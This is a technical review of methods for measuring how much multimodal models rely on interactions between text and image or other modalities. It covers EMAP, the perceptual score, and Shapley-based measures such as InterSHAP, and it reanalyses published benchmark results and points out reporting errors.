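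Hessel and Lee compare this with an average agreement of 96% between seeds, which excludes T-VIS. Including T-VIS lowers the average to 93%. Neither average shows that the two kinds of model differ. Training an SVM involves little randomness, so a new seed changes almost none of its answers, and projection changes more. Training LXMERT involves much more randomness, and on all three of its tasks a new seed changes more answers than projection does.

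The T-VIS results show that the number of changed answers isn't enough to judge the effect on accuracy. Retraining with a new seed changed 24.5% of answers, but the score stayed almost the same, at 53.2, because a new seed mostly replaces some mistakes with others. Projection changed only 14.5% of answers, but the score fell to 51.0. When projection changed an answer and one of the two versions was right, the original was right 55% of the time, compared with close to 50% on the other tasks.

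### Why additive models fail on most logical functions

Additive versions do very well on real tasks, but Hessel and Lee found limits to what additive models can handle when they tested them on random logical circuits. They gave the models every possible input and measured how well the models fitted those same inputs, so too little data or poor features could not explain a failure.

With two bits per modality, an additive model with a cut-off can still compute some complicated functions. Hessel and Lee give this example, where t1 and t2 are the text bits and v1 and v2 the image bits:

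(t2 and not v2) or (t1 and t2 and v1) or (not t1 and not v1 and not v2)

It looks like it needs interaction, but ordering the texts and images suitably reveals a simple pattern. Give each text and image the points in brackets and answer "yes" when the total is at least 4:

| | Image 00 (3) | Image 10 (2) | Image 11 (1) | Image 01 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 10 (0) | no | no | no | no |
| Text 00 (1) | yes | no | no | no |
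| Text 01 (2) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Text 11 (3) | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each text gets "yes" for all the images of the text above it, plus one more. An additive model can compute a function whenever the texts can be ordered this way, because it can give more points to a text that gets "yes" for more images. If no such order exists, then two of the texts each get "yes" for an image where the other gets "no". The four pairings of these texts and images form the XOR pattern, which no additive model can compute.

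This condition lets us count the functions that additive models can compute. With one bit per modality, they can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. With two bits, they can compute 6,902 of 65,536, or about one in ten, and with three bits, about one in 67 million.

That rarity helps explain why Hessel and Lee found no such function among more than five million random circuits of that size. One example is "t1 and v1", which an additive model can compute because the other four bits are irrelevant. But five million functions drawn with equal probability would most likely include none. Random circuits don't make every function equally likely, so the count only roughly predicts the experiment's result.

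The circuits show that additive models can compute only a few of the possible functions, but we can't infer from this how many useful tasks are beyond them, because the functions people care about are not a random sample. Some of them, like detecting the insult in the skunk meme, are among the few that an additive model can compute.

### Three possible explanations

Hessel and Lee offer three hypotheses for why additive versions do so well on these tasks even though they fail on most logical functions.

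If removing interactions barely lowers accuracy, one possible explanation is that the tasks don't require complex reasoning across text and image. This would not explain why people outperform a model on some task, since the model may lack interactions that people use. Even where an additive model does as well as people, adding a few well-chosen examples to the data can often make it fail. The model would then have learned enough for the test set without learning what the task was meant to capture. Hessel and Lee suggest estimating how well people would do if they could only combine separate judgements of text and image.

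Another hypothesis is that interactions take a lot of data to learn. Some of the 2020 scores fit this. Without the linear model's scores, LXMERT did worse than the linear model on the 1,300 Instagram posts (83.0 against 90.4 on I-INT) and on the 600 tweets of T-ST1 (66.4 against 75.6), but better on the two datasets of about 4,000 tweets. R-POP fits less well, because it has over 20 times as many posts as T-VIS and interactions still added nothing. But popularity may depend on many things besides the post itself.

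The remaining hypothesis is that the single-modality models were too weak. If a vision network can't detect the dog's eyebrows, the multimodal model can't combine them with the caption. Better text and image models could lead to more interaction, though they would also strengthen additive models. Testing this would require repeating the projections on the same tasks with newer models.

### Later work

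Searches found no EMAP scores for memes, sarcasm, medical data or large vision-language models, though some may exist. One likely reason is the amount of computation required, since even 500 examples require scoring 250,000 image-text pairs.

In the closest follow-up, *Beyond Additive Fusion*, Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022) extended EMAP's split to three modalities: words, facial expressions and tone of voice. The additive part is the sum of three averages, each of which fixes one modality and varies the other two, minus twice the overall mean. This requires 125 million scores for 500 examples, so they used the split only to check their models and built a network that separates the parts itself.

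Their network has an additive part and further branches that take two or three modalities at once. The additive part is trained to predict the label on its own, and the other branches are trained to correct its remaining errors. Removing those branches after training is less like EMAP than like comparing the model with a separately trained additive one, a comparison Hessel and Lee also recommend.

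Wörtwein and colleagues tested the network on five sentiment and emotion datasets and on the Instagram intent data from I-INT. Removing the interaction branches lowered the average score from 0.599 to 0.587. That average mixes correlations, accuracy and AUC, so its exact value means little, but the drop is small, as in most of the 2020 results. Wörtwein and colleagues conclude that additive contributions matter most, but that the best performance still requires interactions.

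Removing the interaction branch changed the predicted probabilities on the Instagram posts. Added up over the seven classes, the changes averaged 0.32 for posts where annotators thought that image and caption amplified each other, and 0.26 to 0.27 for the others. So interactions can noticeably affect one model's output on a dataset where projection barely affected a different model's score in the 2020 test.

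They also tried a test similar to the human baseline that Hessel and Lee had suggested. Crowd workers rated the emotion in 100 video clips from the transcript, the silent video and the muffled sound separately, and then from the full clip. A weighted sum of the three separate ratings explained 85% of the variance in the full-clip ratings. Human judgement of emotion in speech therefore seems largely additive, which supports the hypothesis that some tasks need little interaction.

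*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* compares four ways of combining tissue images with gene activity. The chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by survival ranges from 64% to 82%, while interaction makes up only 3% to 5% of each model's output. The better models don't use more interaction, which is similar to the result on T-ST2. But this study uses a different measure, interaction's share of the output, and even a small share could change some predictions.

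Researchers have compared sarcasm detection models without projecting them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *InterCLIP-MEP* that existing detectors rely too much on misleading cues in the text. On *MMSD3.0* (2025), a benchmark of posts with several images, multimodal models do only slightly better than text-only ones. The paper attributes the small gap to the models' failure to relate the images to one another, so the images may contain more useful information than these models extract.

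The evidence on hateful memes is harder to interpret. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) repeats the organisers' conclusion that models which process text and image jointly do considerably better than models which combine them at the end. But in the organisers' own baselines, the bitransformer had no such advantage when the image features were the same. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) models interactions between text and image features and reached an AUC of 85.8 on the same data, above the human score of 82.65. A model that multiplies features can still be mostly additive, so a projection or similar test is needed to show how much of that score depends on interaction.

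For large vision-language models, the available evidence comes from information decomposition, which measures synergy instead of projecting the model. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) covers 20 models and finds that synergy exceeds the information unique to the text on three benchmarks, including the general test MMBench. But on three others, including MMMU's exam questions and PMC-VQA's medical questions, the text's unique share is above 60%.

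## Shuffling one modality to see whether the model notices

EMAP needs a score for every text with every image, which takes a lot of computation. A faster test gives each text an image from another example and measures how much accuracy the model loses. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) suggests reporting this loss alongside accuracy. A large loss means that the model relies on having the right image, but it doesn't show whether the model adds up separate contributions from image and text or uses interactions between them. A small loss is more informative because it limits how much interactions can be helping.

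### How the score works

Take a test set of N questions t_i, each with an image v_i and a correct answer y_i, and write ŷ(t,v) for the answer the model chooses. Before normalisation, the perceptual score of the image is

P_V = accuracy on the real pairs − (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j 1[ŷ(t_i, v_j) = y_i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the average accuracy when each question keeps its own correct answer but gets the image of a random example. The score of the question works the same way, with random questions in place of random images. A score can be negative if the model does better with the wrong input than with the right one.

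The double sum covers the same N² pairings as EMAP's table, but a random sample of them is enough. Gat and colleagues drew five random images for each question and repeated the calculation five times. On visual question answering, their normalised scores all had standard deviations below half a point. With 500 examples, each calculation needs 3,000 answers, compared with EMAP's 250,000 scores.

They tested LXMERT, the model to which Hessel and Lee had applied their projection method, on VQA 2.0. It answered 68.97% of the questions correctly with the right images and 36.46% with shuffled ones, a loss of 32.51 points. Shuffling the questions instead lowered its accuracy to 27.41%, a loss of 41.56 points.

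Shuffling removes information, but the replacement can also mislead the model. With shuffled questions, LXMERT did worse than always giving the most common answer, which scores 31.42%. With shuffled images, it also did worse than the question-only models in Hessel and Lee's comparison, which reached 44.3% on VQA 2.0. Unlike LXMERT, those models had learned to answer without images. The loss of 32.51 points therefore shows how much this trained model relies on the image, but overstates how much the image adds to what a model can learn from the question.

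### Two ways to normalise

Losing 20 points means more on a task where guessing already gives 50% than on one where it gives 3%. Gat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by one of two numbers:

- Task normalisation divides by 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer. For LXMERT's images this is 32.51 / (100 − 31.42) = 47.4%.
- Model normalisation divides by the model's own accuracy. For LXMERT's images this is 32.51 / 68.97 = 47.1%.

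The two happen to agree here, but they diverge when one looks at LXMERT's results by type of question:

| Questions | Accuracy | Images shuffled | Most common answer | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85.30% | 64.58% | 49.49% | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| Number | 52.73% | 14.55% | 19.01% | 47.1% | 72.4% |
| Other | 60.86% | 16.81% | 3.47% | 45.6% | 72.4% |

Gat and colleagues conclude that models mostly ignore the image when answering yes/no questions and rely on which answers are common, but this conclusion depends on how the scores are normalised. Even if LXMERT lost all use of the image, it could still get about half of these questions right by guessing, so its model-normalised score would be only about 42%. Task normalisation accounts for guessing, and by that measure LXMERT relies on images almost as much for yes/no questions as for the others.

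Task normalisation has a different weakness, which is that the score partly measures how good the model is. If shuffling brings two models down to the same level, the one that started higher gets the higher score. Gat and colleagues recommend looking at both versions.

### A record that barely used the images

The clearest result comes from VQA-CP, a version of VQA with new training and test sets. The common answers to each type of question differ between the two sets, so a model that memorises them in training should do badly on the test.

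Gat and colleagues compared three models on it. The most accurate was CSS (Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing), which makes extra training examples by masking important objects in the image or words in the question, and then gives these examples different answers. An earlier method, LMH, uses a question-only model during training to discourage the main model from relying on question patterns. Shuffling the images had very different effects on the two:

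| Questions | LMH | LMH, images shuffled | CSS | CSS, images shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 73.75% | 60.49% | 83.11% | 82.52% |
| Number | 37.40% | 30.35% | 51.34% | 44.50% |
| Other | 46.10% | 10.17% | 46.48% | 10.12% |
| All | 52.23% | 27.14% | 57.89% | 36.46% |

On yes/no questions, CSS was almost as accurate with random images as with the right ones. On number questions, it beat LMH by 13.9 points with the right images and by 14.2 points with random ones, so this gain did not depend on having the right image either. On the remaining questions, CSS hardly differed from LMH.

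To find out where the gain came from, Gat and colleagues looked at the first words of questions for which shuffling the image made little difference. In the original training set, the answer to yes/no questions starting with "has" was always "no". In the test set, it was always "yes" according to their table, though their text gives 88%. CSS added as many "yes" examples to the training set as there were "no" examples. LMH answered "yes" to 47% of these test questions, and CSS answered "yes" to all of them. For questions starting with "is a", the original training answers were all "yes", the test answers were all "no", and CSS answered "no" 99% of the time.

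An even split doesn't obviously push a model toward the answer that is correct in the test set, so these counts don't fully explain what CSS learned. They did lead Gat and colleagues to train LMH on the examples from CSS with their new answers, but with every image and question left unmasked. It reached 57.54%, a gain of 5.3 points over the original LMH, compared with 5.7 for CSS. Changing the training answers was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the gain, and the masking contributed little.

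This result also limits how much of CSS's accuracy can require an interaction. A model given a random image is in effect a question-only model, because the image contains no information about the example. Question-only models are additive, so an additive model can answer at least 82.52% of these yes/no questions correctly, and at most 0.6 points of CSS's accuracy on them can require an interaction. The same argument applies to any model with two inputs. Shuffling each input in turn gives two drops in accuracy, and the smaller drop is the most accuracy that could require an interaction. For LXMERT on VQA 2.0, that limit is 32.5 points, which rules out very little.

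### SocialIQ and the mood of the answer

SocialIQ is a dataset about social situations in videos. The model gets a video, a question and a proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is right. Always giving the more common label scores 57.14%. Gat and colleagues reproduced the published baseline, which scored 64.84%, and built a somewhat better model called FGA:

| Model | All inputs | Video shuffled | Question shuffled | Answer shuffled |
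|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 64.84% | 63.79% | 64.32% | 56.73% |
| FGA | 67.38% | 64.42% | 65.19% | 57.11% |

Shuffling the proposed answers lowered both models' scores to about chance, while shuffling the videos lowered them by 1 to 3 points. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the answer text alone. It scored 68.65%, higher than both models, which were also given the video and the question.

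The tone of an answer helped predict its label, since correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones often contained words such as "uncomfortable". An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier with no training on SocialIQ reached 66.7%, which is also above the published baseline. For these models, the score correctly identified an input that was enough to do the task without the others. The answer-only classifier was still necessary because shuffling cannot show how well a model would do if it were trained on one input alone.

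### Do more accurate models rely less on images?

In their abstract, Gat and colleagues draw a broader conclusion. They report "a surprisingly consistent trend across four popular datasets": recent, more accurate models for visual question answering and visual dialogue tend to perceive the visual data less than their predecessors. Their own figures show this on VQA-CP but not on VQA 2.0:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Loss with shuffled images | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
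|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0, LMH | 54.3% | 26.4 | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| VQA 2.0, BUTD | 63.1% | 28.7 | 41.9% | 45.5% |
| VQA 2.0, BAN | 65.7% | 30.6 | 44.6% | 46.6% |
| VQA 2.0, LXMERT | 69.0% | 32.5 | 47.4% | 47.1% |
| VQA-CP, LMH | 52.2% | 25.1 | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| VQA-CP, RMFE | 54.2% | 24.3 | 27.1% | 44.8% |
| VQA-CP, CSS | 57.9% | 21.4 | 26.4% | 37.0% |

On VQA 2.0, the loss and the task-normalised score both rise with accuracy, contrary to the claim. The model-normalised score is highest for LMH, the least accurate model, but LMH is a special case because its training discourages reliance on the question. Among the other three models, this score also rises with accuracy.

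On VQA-CP, reliance on images falls as accuracy rises, but almost all of the fall comes from CSS's results on yes/no questions. Shuffling the images lowers the three models' accuracy by 6.8 to 7.1 points on number questions and by 35.9 to 36.4 points on "other" questions. On yes/no questions, it lowers LMH's accuracy by 13.3 points, RMFE's by 12.0 and CSS's by 0.6.

The table above uses recomputed values for RMFE and LMH on VQA-CP because the preprint's model-normalised scores don't match the losses and accuracies beside them. Dividing loss by accuracy gives image scores of 44.8% for RMFE and 48.0% for LMH, where the preprint has 47.2% and 45.4%. For each individual question type, the preprint swaps the two models' values. The errors are much larger in the question scores over all question types, which are 55.9% and 54.1% in the preprint but 85.9% and 86.3% when recomputed.

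This changes one of the paper's conclusions. Gat and colleagues report that CSS has the highest question score, 86.3%, and suggest that the question may therefore serve as a shortcut. With the corrected values, all three models have almost the same question score, though CSS still relies on the image noticeably less than the other two.

Task normalisation is also awkward on VQA-CP because it depends on the training set. The extra examples in CSS changed which answer was most common in training, so Gat and colleagues divide the loss of CSS by 81.1 and the losses of the other two models by 89.6, although all three are tested on the same questions. Dividing by 89.6 for all three would lower the CSS figure from 26.4% to 23.9%, making the fall on VQA-CP a little steeper.

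Visual dialogue, where the model ranks 100 possible replies to a question about an image, gives mixed results. Gat and colleagues tested three models with two measures. NDCG gives credit for every acceptable reply, and on this measure the loss from shuffling images rises with the model's score:

- FGA scores 56.0 and loses 9.3.
- LS, a pretrained model, scores 64.9 and loses 13.4.
- LS (CE), a version of LS fine-tuned on examples with several acceptable replies, scores 75.2 and loses 17.8.

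MRR depends only on the rank of a single correct reply. LS again scores higher than FGA (69.0 against 66.1) and loses more when the images are shuffled (16.9 against 14.0). LS (CE) has the lowest MRR, 52.2, and the largest loss, 17.3, so this one comparison fits the claim. On SocialIQ, the more accurate of the two models relies more on the video.

CSS set a record without making better use of images, but these results don't support a general trend away from using them.

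### Why a high score does not show an interaction

Three small models from the earlier examples show how closely the scores of an additive model can resemble those of an interactive one. For AND and XOR, the text and image are independent fair bits:

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Either input shuffled | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, using points and a cut-off | Additive | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25% |
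| Comparing the number of apples with n | Additive | 100% | about 50% | about 100% | about 50% |
| XOR | Interactive | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The apple model, which only subtracts n from the number of apples and contains no interaction, gets practically the same scores as a perfect XOR model, which is purely interaction. No choice of normalisation can separate them, because the two models' accuracies match each other both before and after shuffling.

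The AND model reaches a task-normalised score of 100% for both inputs in a different way. With a random image, it still correctly answers every example where the text bit is 0, and half of the others. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, the same as always answering "no".

Artificial data from Gat and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a trained network. Each example has three inputs, a, b and c, built from random numbers. The label depends on the product of the numbers behind a and b, with c adding to that product. (The written recipe leaves c out of the rule for the label, but the results make sense only if c is part of it.) So a and b interact, and c has a separate additive effect. With c at its strongest, shuffling one input at a time had these effects:

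| Model | Accuracy | Loss for a | Loss for b | Loss for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.9% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| Neural network | 96.7% | 22.5 | 21.8 | 32.6 |

The drops in the network's accuracy when a, b and c are shuffled don't show which inputs interact, since the largest drop is for c, which doesn't interact with the others. The interaction shows up only in a comparison with logistic regression, which is additive and so cannot use a or b. When Gat and colleagues removed the effect of c, the network's accuracy was 100% and fell by about 50 points when either a or b was shuffled, while logistic regression did no better than guessing.

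LXMERT lost 32.5 points on VQA 2.0 when the images were shuffled, but an additive model could lose just as much. EMAP would leave an additive model's accuracy unchanged, and in Hessel and Lee's test on the same dataset it lowered LXMERT's by 29.8 points. The two experiments used different samples, so one loss shouldn't be subtracted from the other. Together they show that LXMERT relies on images and does so largely through their interaction with the text. The perceptual score alone could have shown only that it relies on images.

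### Swaps within and across classes

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, likewise object that the perceptual score cannot measure cooperation between modalities, and propose a separate score based on Shapley values. They also criticise the random swap because the replacement may come from an example with either the same label as the original or a different one. They argue that these two kinds of swap change the score in opposite directions and can cancel each other out, so they report them separately.

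One of their tests uses B-T4SA, a set of tweets with images, which a model has to classify as positive, neutral or negative. For a model that joins text and image at the start, shuffling the text gave these model-normalised losses:

- Within the same class: −0.04%
- Across classes: 97.34%
- At random: 65.00%

These figures show dilution by harmless swaps, not cancellation of losses by gains. With three equally common classes, a third of random swaps are within the same class and cause almost no loss. The expected overall loss is therefore (1/3)(−0.04) + (2/3)(97.34) = 64.9%, close to the 65.00% that Hu and colleagues measured. Across their three datasets, the few negative losses are close to zero, the lowest being −0.62% with a standard deviation of 1.50. Cancellation is possible in principle, but their results contain no substantial case of it.

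The separate scores are still useful because they show what information the model uses from an input. On B-T4SA, the model apparently uses only the sentiment of the text, so text from any other tweet with the same sentiment works equally well.

SNLI shows a different pattern. It consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Hu and colleagues treat the two sentences as separate modalities. They compared a late-fusion model, which processes the sentences separately and joins them only at the end, with a dense-fusion model, which exchanges information between them at every layer:

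| Model | Accuracy | Second sentence swapped within class | Second sentence swapped across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 69.77% | 7.07% | 60.69% |
| Dense fusion | 84.91% | 47.50% | 67.87% |

The losses are again model-normalised. The dense-fusion model loses a lot when the second sentence is replaced with one from another pair with the same label, since the new pair may not fit that label. For example, "A man is outdoors" follows from a sentence about a man in a park, but not from one about a woman in a kitchen, even if both original pairs were labelled as implications. The late-fusion model loses much less from this swap, which suggests that it mostly judges the second sentence by itself.

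If text and image are independent once the label is known, swapping images between examples with the same label creates pairs with the same distribution as the real ones, so no model, additive or interactive, would lose accuracy on average. A clear loss from such swaps therefore means that the text and image are related beyond sharing a label, and that the model's accuracy depends on that relation.

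Even a drop in accuracy after swaps within a class doesn't prove an interaction. In the apple example, if we swap the questions of two pictures whose correct answer is "yes", the picture with fewer apples gets a number that is too high, and the additive model answers "no". This model does nothing but subtract, yet its accuracy after such swaps is only slightly above 50%.

Hu and colleagues also point out that, for models with three or more inputs, the perceptual score can miss information that several inputs share, because it measures what an input adds when all the others are present. Suppose each of three inputs reveals the correct answer and the model takes a majority vote. Shuffling any one of them leaves two correct votes, so all three score zero although the model is always right.

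Something similar may explain why shuffling the image captions in visual dialogue worsened the three models' results by at most 1.2 points on either measure. Gat and colleagues say that the models seem to ignore the captions and suggest that captions are redundant, presumably because the other inputs already cover their content. They also tested a model that counts people in a crowd from a picture and a sound recording. Shuffling the sound worsened its results by 3.8 points with high-quality pictures and by 5.9 or 9.9 points with low-quality ones (the printed figures disagree). How much a model relies on one input thus depends on how good the other inputs are, even if the model only adds the inputs' contributions together.

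## Shapley measures of what two modalities add together

Hu and colleagues prefer Shapley values to the perceptual score because Shapley values also measure what an input adds when the others are missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who earned it together.

### A game with two players

Suppose Ann earns 40 working alone, Ben earns 20 working alone, and together they earn 100. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, Ann brings in 40 and Ben adds 60. If Ben starts, he brings in 20 and Ann adds 80. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over the two orders, so Ann gets (40 + 80)/2 = 60 and Ben gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

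For n players, write w(S) for what a group S earns. The Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [w(S with i) − w(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups that don't include i. The weight is the share of possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The values of all players add up to w(everyone) − w(nobody).

To see how much Ann and Ben gain by working together, we need a different quantity, the interaction term:

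w(both) − w(Ann) − w(Ben) + w(neither)

Here the interaction term is 100 − 40 − 20 + 0 = 40. Each player's Shapley value is what they earn alone plus half of this 40. If Ann instead earned 60 alone and Ben 40, and they still earned 100 together, the interaction term would be zero, but their Shapley values would still be 60 and 40.

With more than two players, the interaction between i and j can depend on who else is there. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the interaction term over all groups S of other players:

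I_ij = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [w(S with i and j) − w(S with i) − w(S with j) + w(S)]

With two players, the only possible S is the empty group, and the index is just the interaction term.

### The interaction term and the EMAP residual

To apply this to a model, let the text and the image be the players and the model's score for one answer be the payout. Since the model can't run without an image, calculating w(text) requires something to stand in for it. One option is to average the scores over all the images in the test set, as EMAP does. For pair i this gives:

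- w(both) = f(t_i, v_i), the original score
- w(text) = the average of row i in EMAP's table
- w(image) = the average of column i
- w(neither) = μ, the average of the whole table

The interaction term is then f(t_i, v_i) minus the row average, minus the column average, plus μ. This equals the residual, the part of the score that EMAP discards. For pair 2 in the worked example, it is 3.0 − 1.63 − 1.07 + 0.60 = 0.90, as before.

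One could also use a single fixed text and a single fixed image as stand-ins. A bad choice can't create an interaction in an additive score, but it can change the size of the interaction in a non-additive score.

### Why shares of credit cannot show an interaction

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) use Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. The players are pieces of text and patches of the image. They mask randomly sampled groups of players, record how the output changes, and use these changes to estimate each player's Shapley value. They then add up the absolute values separately for the text and the image, and report each sum as a share of the total.

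This method doesn't use the correct answers, so it can detect that a model relies on the image even when the model is wrong. It also avoids a problem with shuffling on tasks where a model judges whether a caption matches an image. If they don't match, a random replacement image usually won't match either, so the model will still be right. Shuffling then suggests that the model ignores the image, although it may have compared the image with the caption.

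Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models and found that CLIP, which encodes text and image separately and then compares the results, relied on both about equally. LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text.

However, an equal split can occur with any amount of interaction. Suppose a model solves XOR with one bit in the image and the other in the text, and assigns its answer a probability of 1 when it has both bits and 0.5 when it has one or neither. Neither bit alone changes the probability, and the interaction term is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley values divide this 0.5 equally, so each modality gets 50% of the credit. A model in which text and image each add 0.25 without interacting gets the same split.

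### How InterSHAP isolates the interaction

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, propose a measure called InterSHAP, which keeps the interaction separate instead of dividing it. With two modalities, the output has three parts:

- the effect of the text, w(text) − w(neither)
- the effect of the image, w(image) − w(neither)
- the interaction term

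The three terms add up to w(both) − w(neither). InterSHAP divides the absolute value of the interaction by the sum of the absolute values of all three. For pair 2 in the EMAP example, this is 0.90 / (1.03 + 0.47 + 0.90), or 38%.

Interaction's share can be large even when the score is close to the overall average. The parts for pair 3 are −0.03, −0.07 and 0.20, so interaction makes up 67%, although the score is only 0.1 above that average. For a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues therefore average each part over the examples before taking absolute values. This reduces the influence of such cases, but it also lets positive and negative interactions cancel out.

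In XOR, the interaction for the probability of the answer "1" is +0.5 for half the pairs and −0.5 for the other half, so these values would cancel completely if one always measured that answer. The plots in the paper instead show the probability of whichever answer the model predicts, which makes the interaction +0.5 for every pair.

A small InterSHAP share also doesn't show that the model's logits contain any interaction, because InterSHAP is computed here from probabilities. In the earlier model with two clues, the logits are additive. If all four cases are equally common, each clue raises the probability by 17 points when both are present and the interaction adds 6 points, so InterSHAP gives 15%.

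### Tests on data with known interactions

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data based on XOR, with 20,000 examples per dataset and about 100 features per modality. Depending on the dataset, the information needed for the label was in one modality, split between the two, repeated in both, or missing altogether. They measured a small neural network on each dataset and, where it made sense, the XOR function itself:

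| Where the information is | XOR function | Network | Network, average of individual shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Split between both | 99.7% | 98.0% | 85.8% |
| Repeated in both | not tested | 38.6% | 37.3% |
| Nowhere | not tested | 57.8% | 40.0% |

The results for the first two datasets are what we would expect from a correct measure. The other datasets have no obvious right answer, because their results depend on what the network happened to learn. With random labels, for example, the network could only learn patterns in noise, and more than half of its output came from useless interactions. Measuring EMAP's effect on accuracy could not reveal these interactions.

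The 38.6% for repeated information is harder to interpret. A model that is certain of its answer given either modality has two effects of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5, because the second input adds nothing. Its interaction share would still be 33%, because the share is calculated from absolute values. The network's plotted interaction, however, was positive, adding 0.19 to the probability of the predicted answer, compared with 0.27 and 0.03 for the separate effects. The network apparently came to rely on the combination even though either input would have been enough.

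The network's share fell to 88.8% when the information was split among three modalities and to 64.1% when it was split among four. One reason is that the label was 1 only if exactly one modality contained a 1, so finding a 1 in two modalities was enough to determine the label. The networks also learned these tasks less well, with F1 scores of 79.2 for three modalities and 76.4 for four, compared with 94.4 for two. Wenderoth and colleagues acknowledge that InterSHAP may also contribute to the drop, because it only measures interactions between pairs of modalities.

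### Shares on medical data

They then applied InterSHAP to two medical datasets, neither of which contains images or text. One has RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, which a network sorts into four types. The other, MIMIC-III, combines hourly measurements of intensive-care patients with fixed facts such as age. Its two tasks are predicting a group of diagnosis codes and predicting mortality.

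| Task | Model | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type | Early fusion | 1.9% |
| Cell type | Intermediate fusion | 1.5% |
| Cell type | Late fusion | 0.4% |
| Diagnosis | Baseline | 1.2% |
| Diagnosis | MVAE | 6.8% |
| Mortality | Baseline | 11.0% |
| Mortality | MVAE | 12.3% |

MVAE is a more complex model that merges the two inputs into a shared representation. It has the larger share on both tasks, but the difference on mortality is well within the spread between runs (2.8 points for MVAE). All the shares are below the 15% that the two-clue model gets with additive logits, so converting logits to probabilities could account for much of the interaction.

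Interaction can matter in some cases even when its average contribution is low. For the 97 B-lymphocyte progenitors, the probability of the predicted type rises 0.52 above its baseline, and interaction accounts for 0.45 of that rise. For the 363 monocyte progenitors, RNA contributes 0.60 and interaction only 0.12. Wenderoth and colleagues conclude that predictions for both of these rare cell types depend largely on interactions, but their plots support this only for the B-lymphocyte progenitors.

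Training can raise the share somewhat. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards synergy. This objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC.

The brain tumour models in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* had similarly low interaction shares. These were calculated from the logarithm of the risk, so the probability scale can't explain them. Even a model that multiplies the two inputs' features had a share of only 3.7%. But the formulas printed in the paper count only half the interaction term as interaction and add the rest to the separate effects. For XOR, these formulas would give 33%, while the paper reports 99.7%, so the calculations probably used the original definition.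 If they used the printed formulas, the true shares would be roughly twice as large.

### Cooperation measured in accuracy

Hu and colleagues apply the interaction term to accuracy instead of the model's output. Their cooperation score for two modalities is

C = accuracy(both) − accuracy(text) − accuracy(image) + accuracy(neither)

They replace a single missing input with zeros. When both are missing, they use the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The scores they report appear to be percentages of each model's accuracy:

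| Dataset | Inputs | Early fusion | Late fusion | Dense fusion | Dynamic dense fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-T4SA | Tweet text and image | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Transcript and audio | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.42 |
| SNLI | Two sentences | 42.52 | 10.55 | 50.95 | 52.06 |

Dynamic dense fusion also learns how strongly to mix the two inputs. The two sentiment datasets show almost no cooperation between inputs. On B-T4SA, a text-only model gets 94.89% and the best model with images gets 95.36%, so images can add little. On CMU-MOSEI, a text-only model gets 80.20% and the best combined model gets 80.67%. Only SNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, has high cooperation scores.

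As with the perceptual score, though, an additive model can get a high value:

| Model | Type | Both | One input | Neither | C before dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, using points and a cut-off | Additive | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25 points |
| Comparing the number of apples with n | Additive | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| XOR | Interactive | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

The apple model's scores are additive and the XOR model's are interactive, but converting the scores into right or wrong answers removes this difference. The same problem could affect the late-fusion result on SNLI, since that model appears to join the two sentences through a single linear layer. If it does, its logits may well be additive, and the cooperation score of 10.55 would not reflect any interaction in them.

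### Interactions between words and image regions

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the interaction index for every pair of a word and an image patch. It reports a synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions, which averages 0.515 on VQA 2.0. This ratio isn't comparable to InterSHAP because it ignores the separate effects of words and patches, so it can't show how much of the output comes from interaction. Random estimation errors would also produce a ratio near 0.5, because about half of them would be positive.

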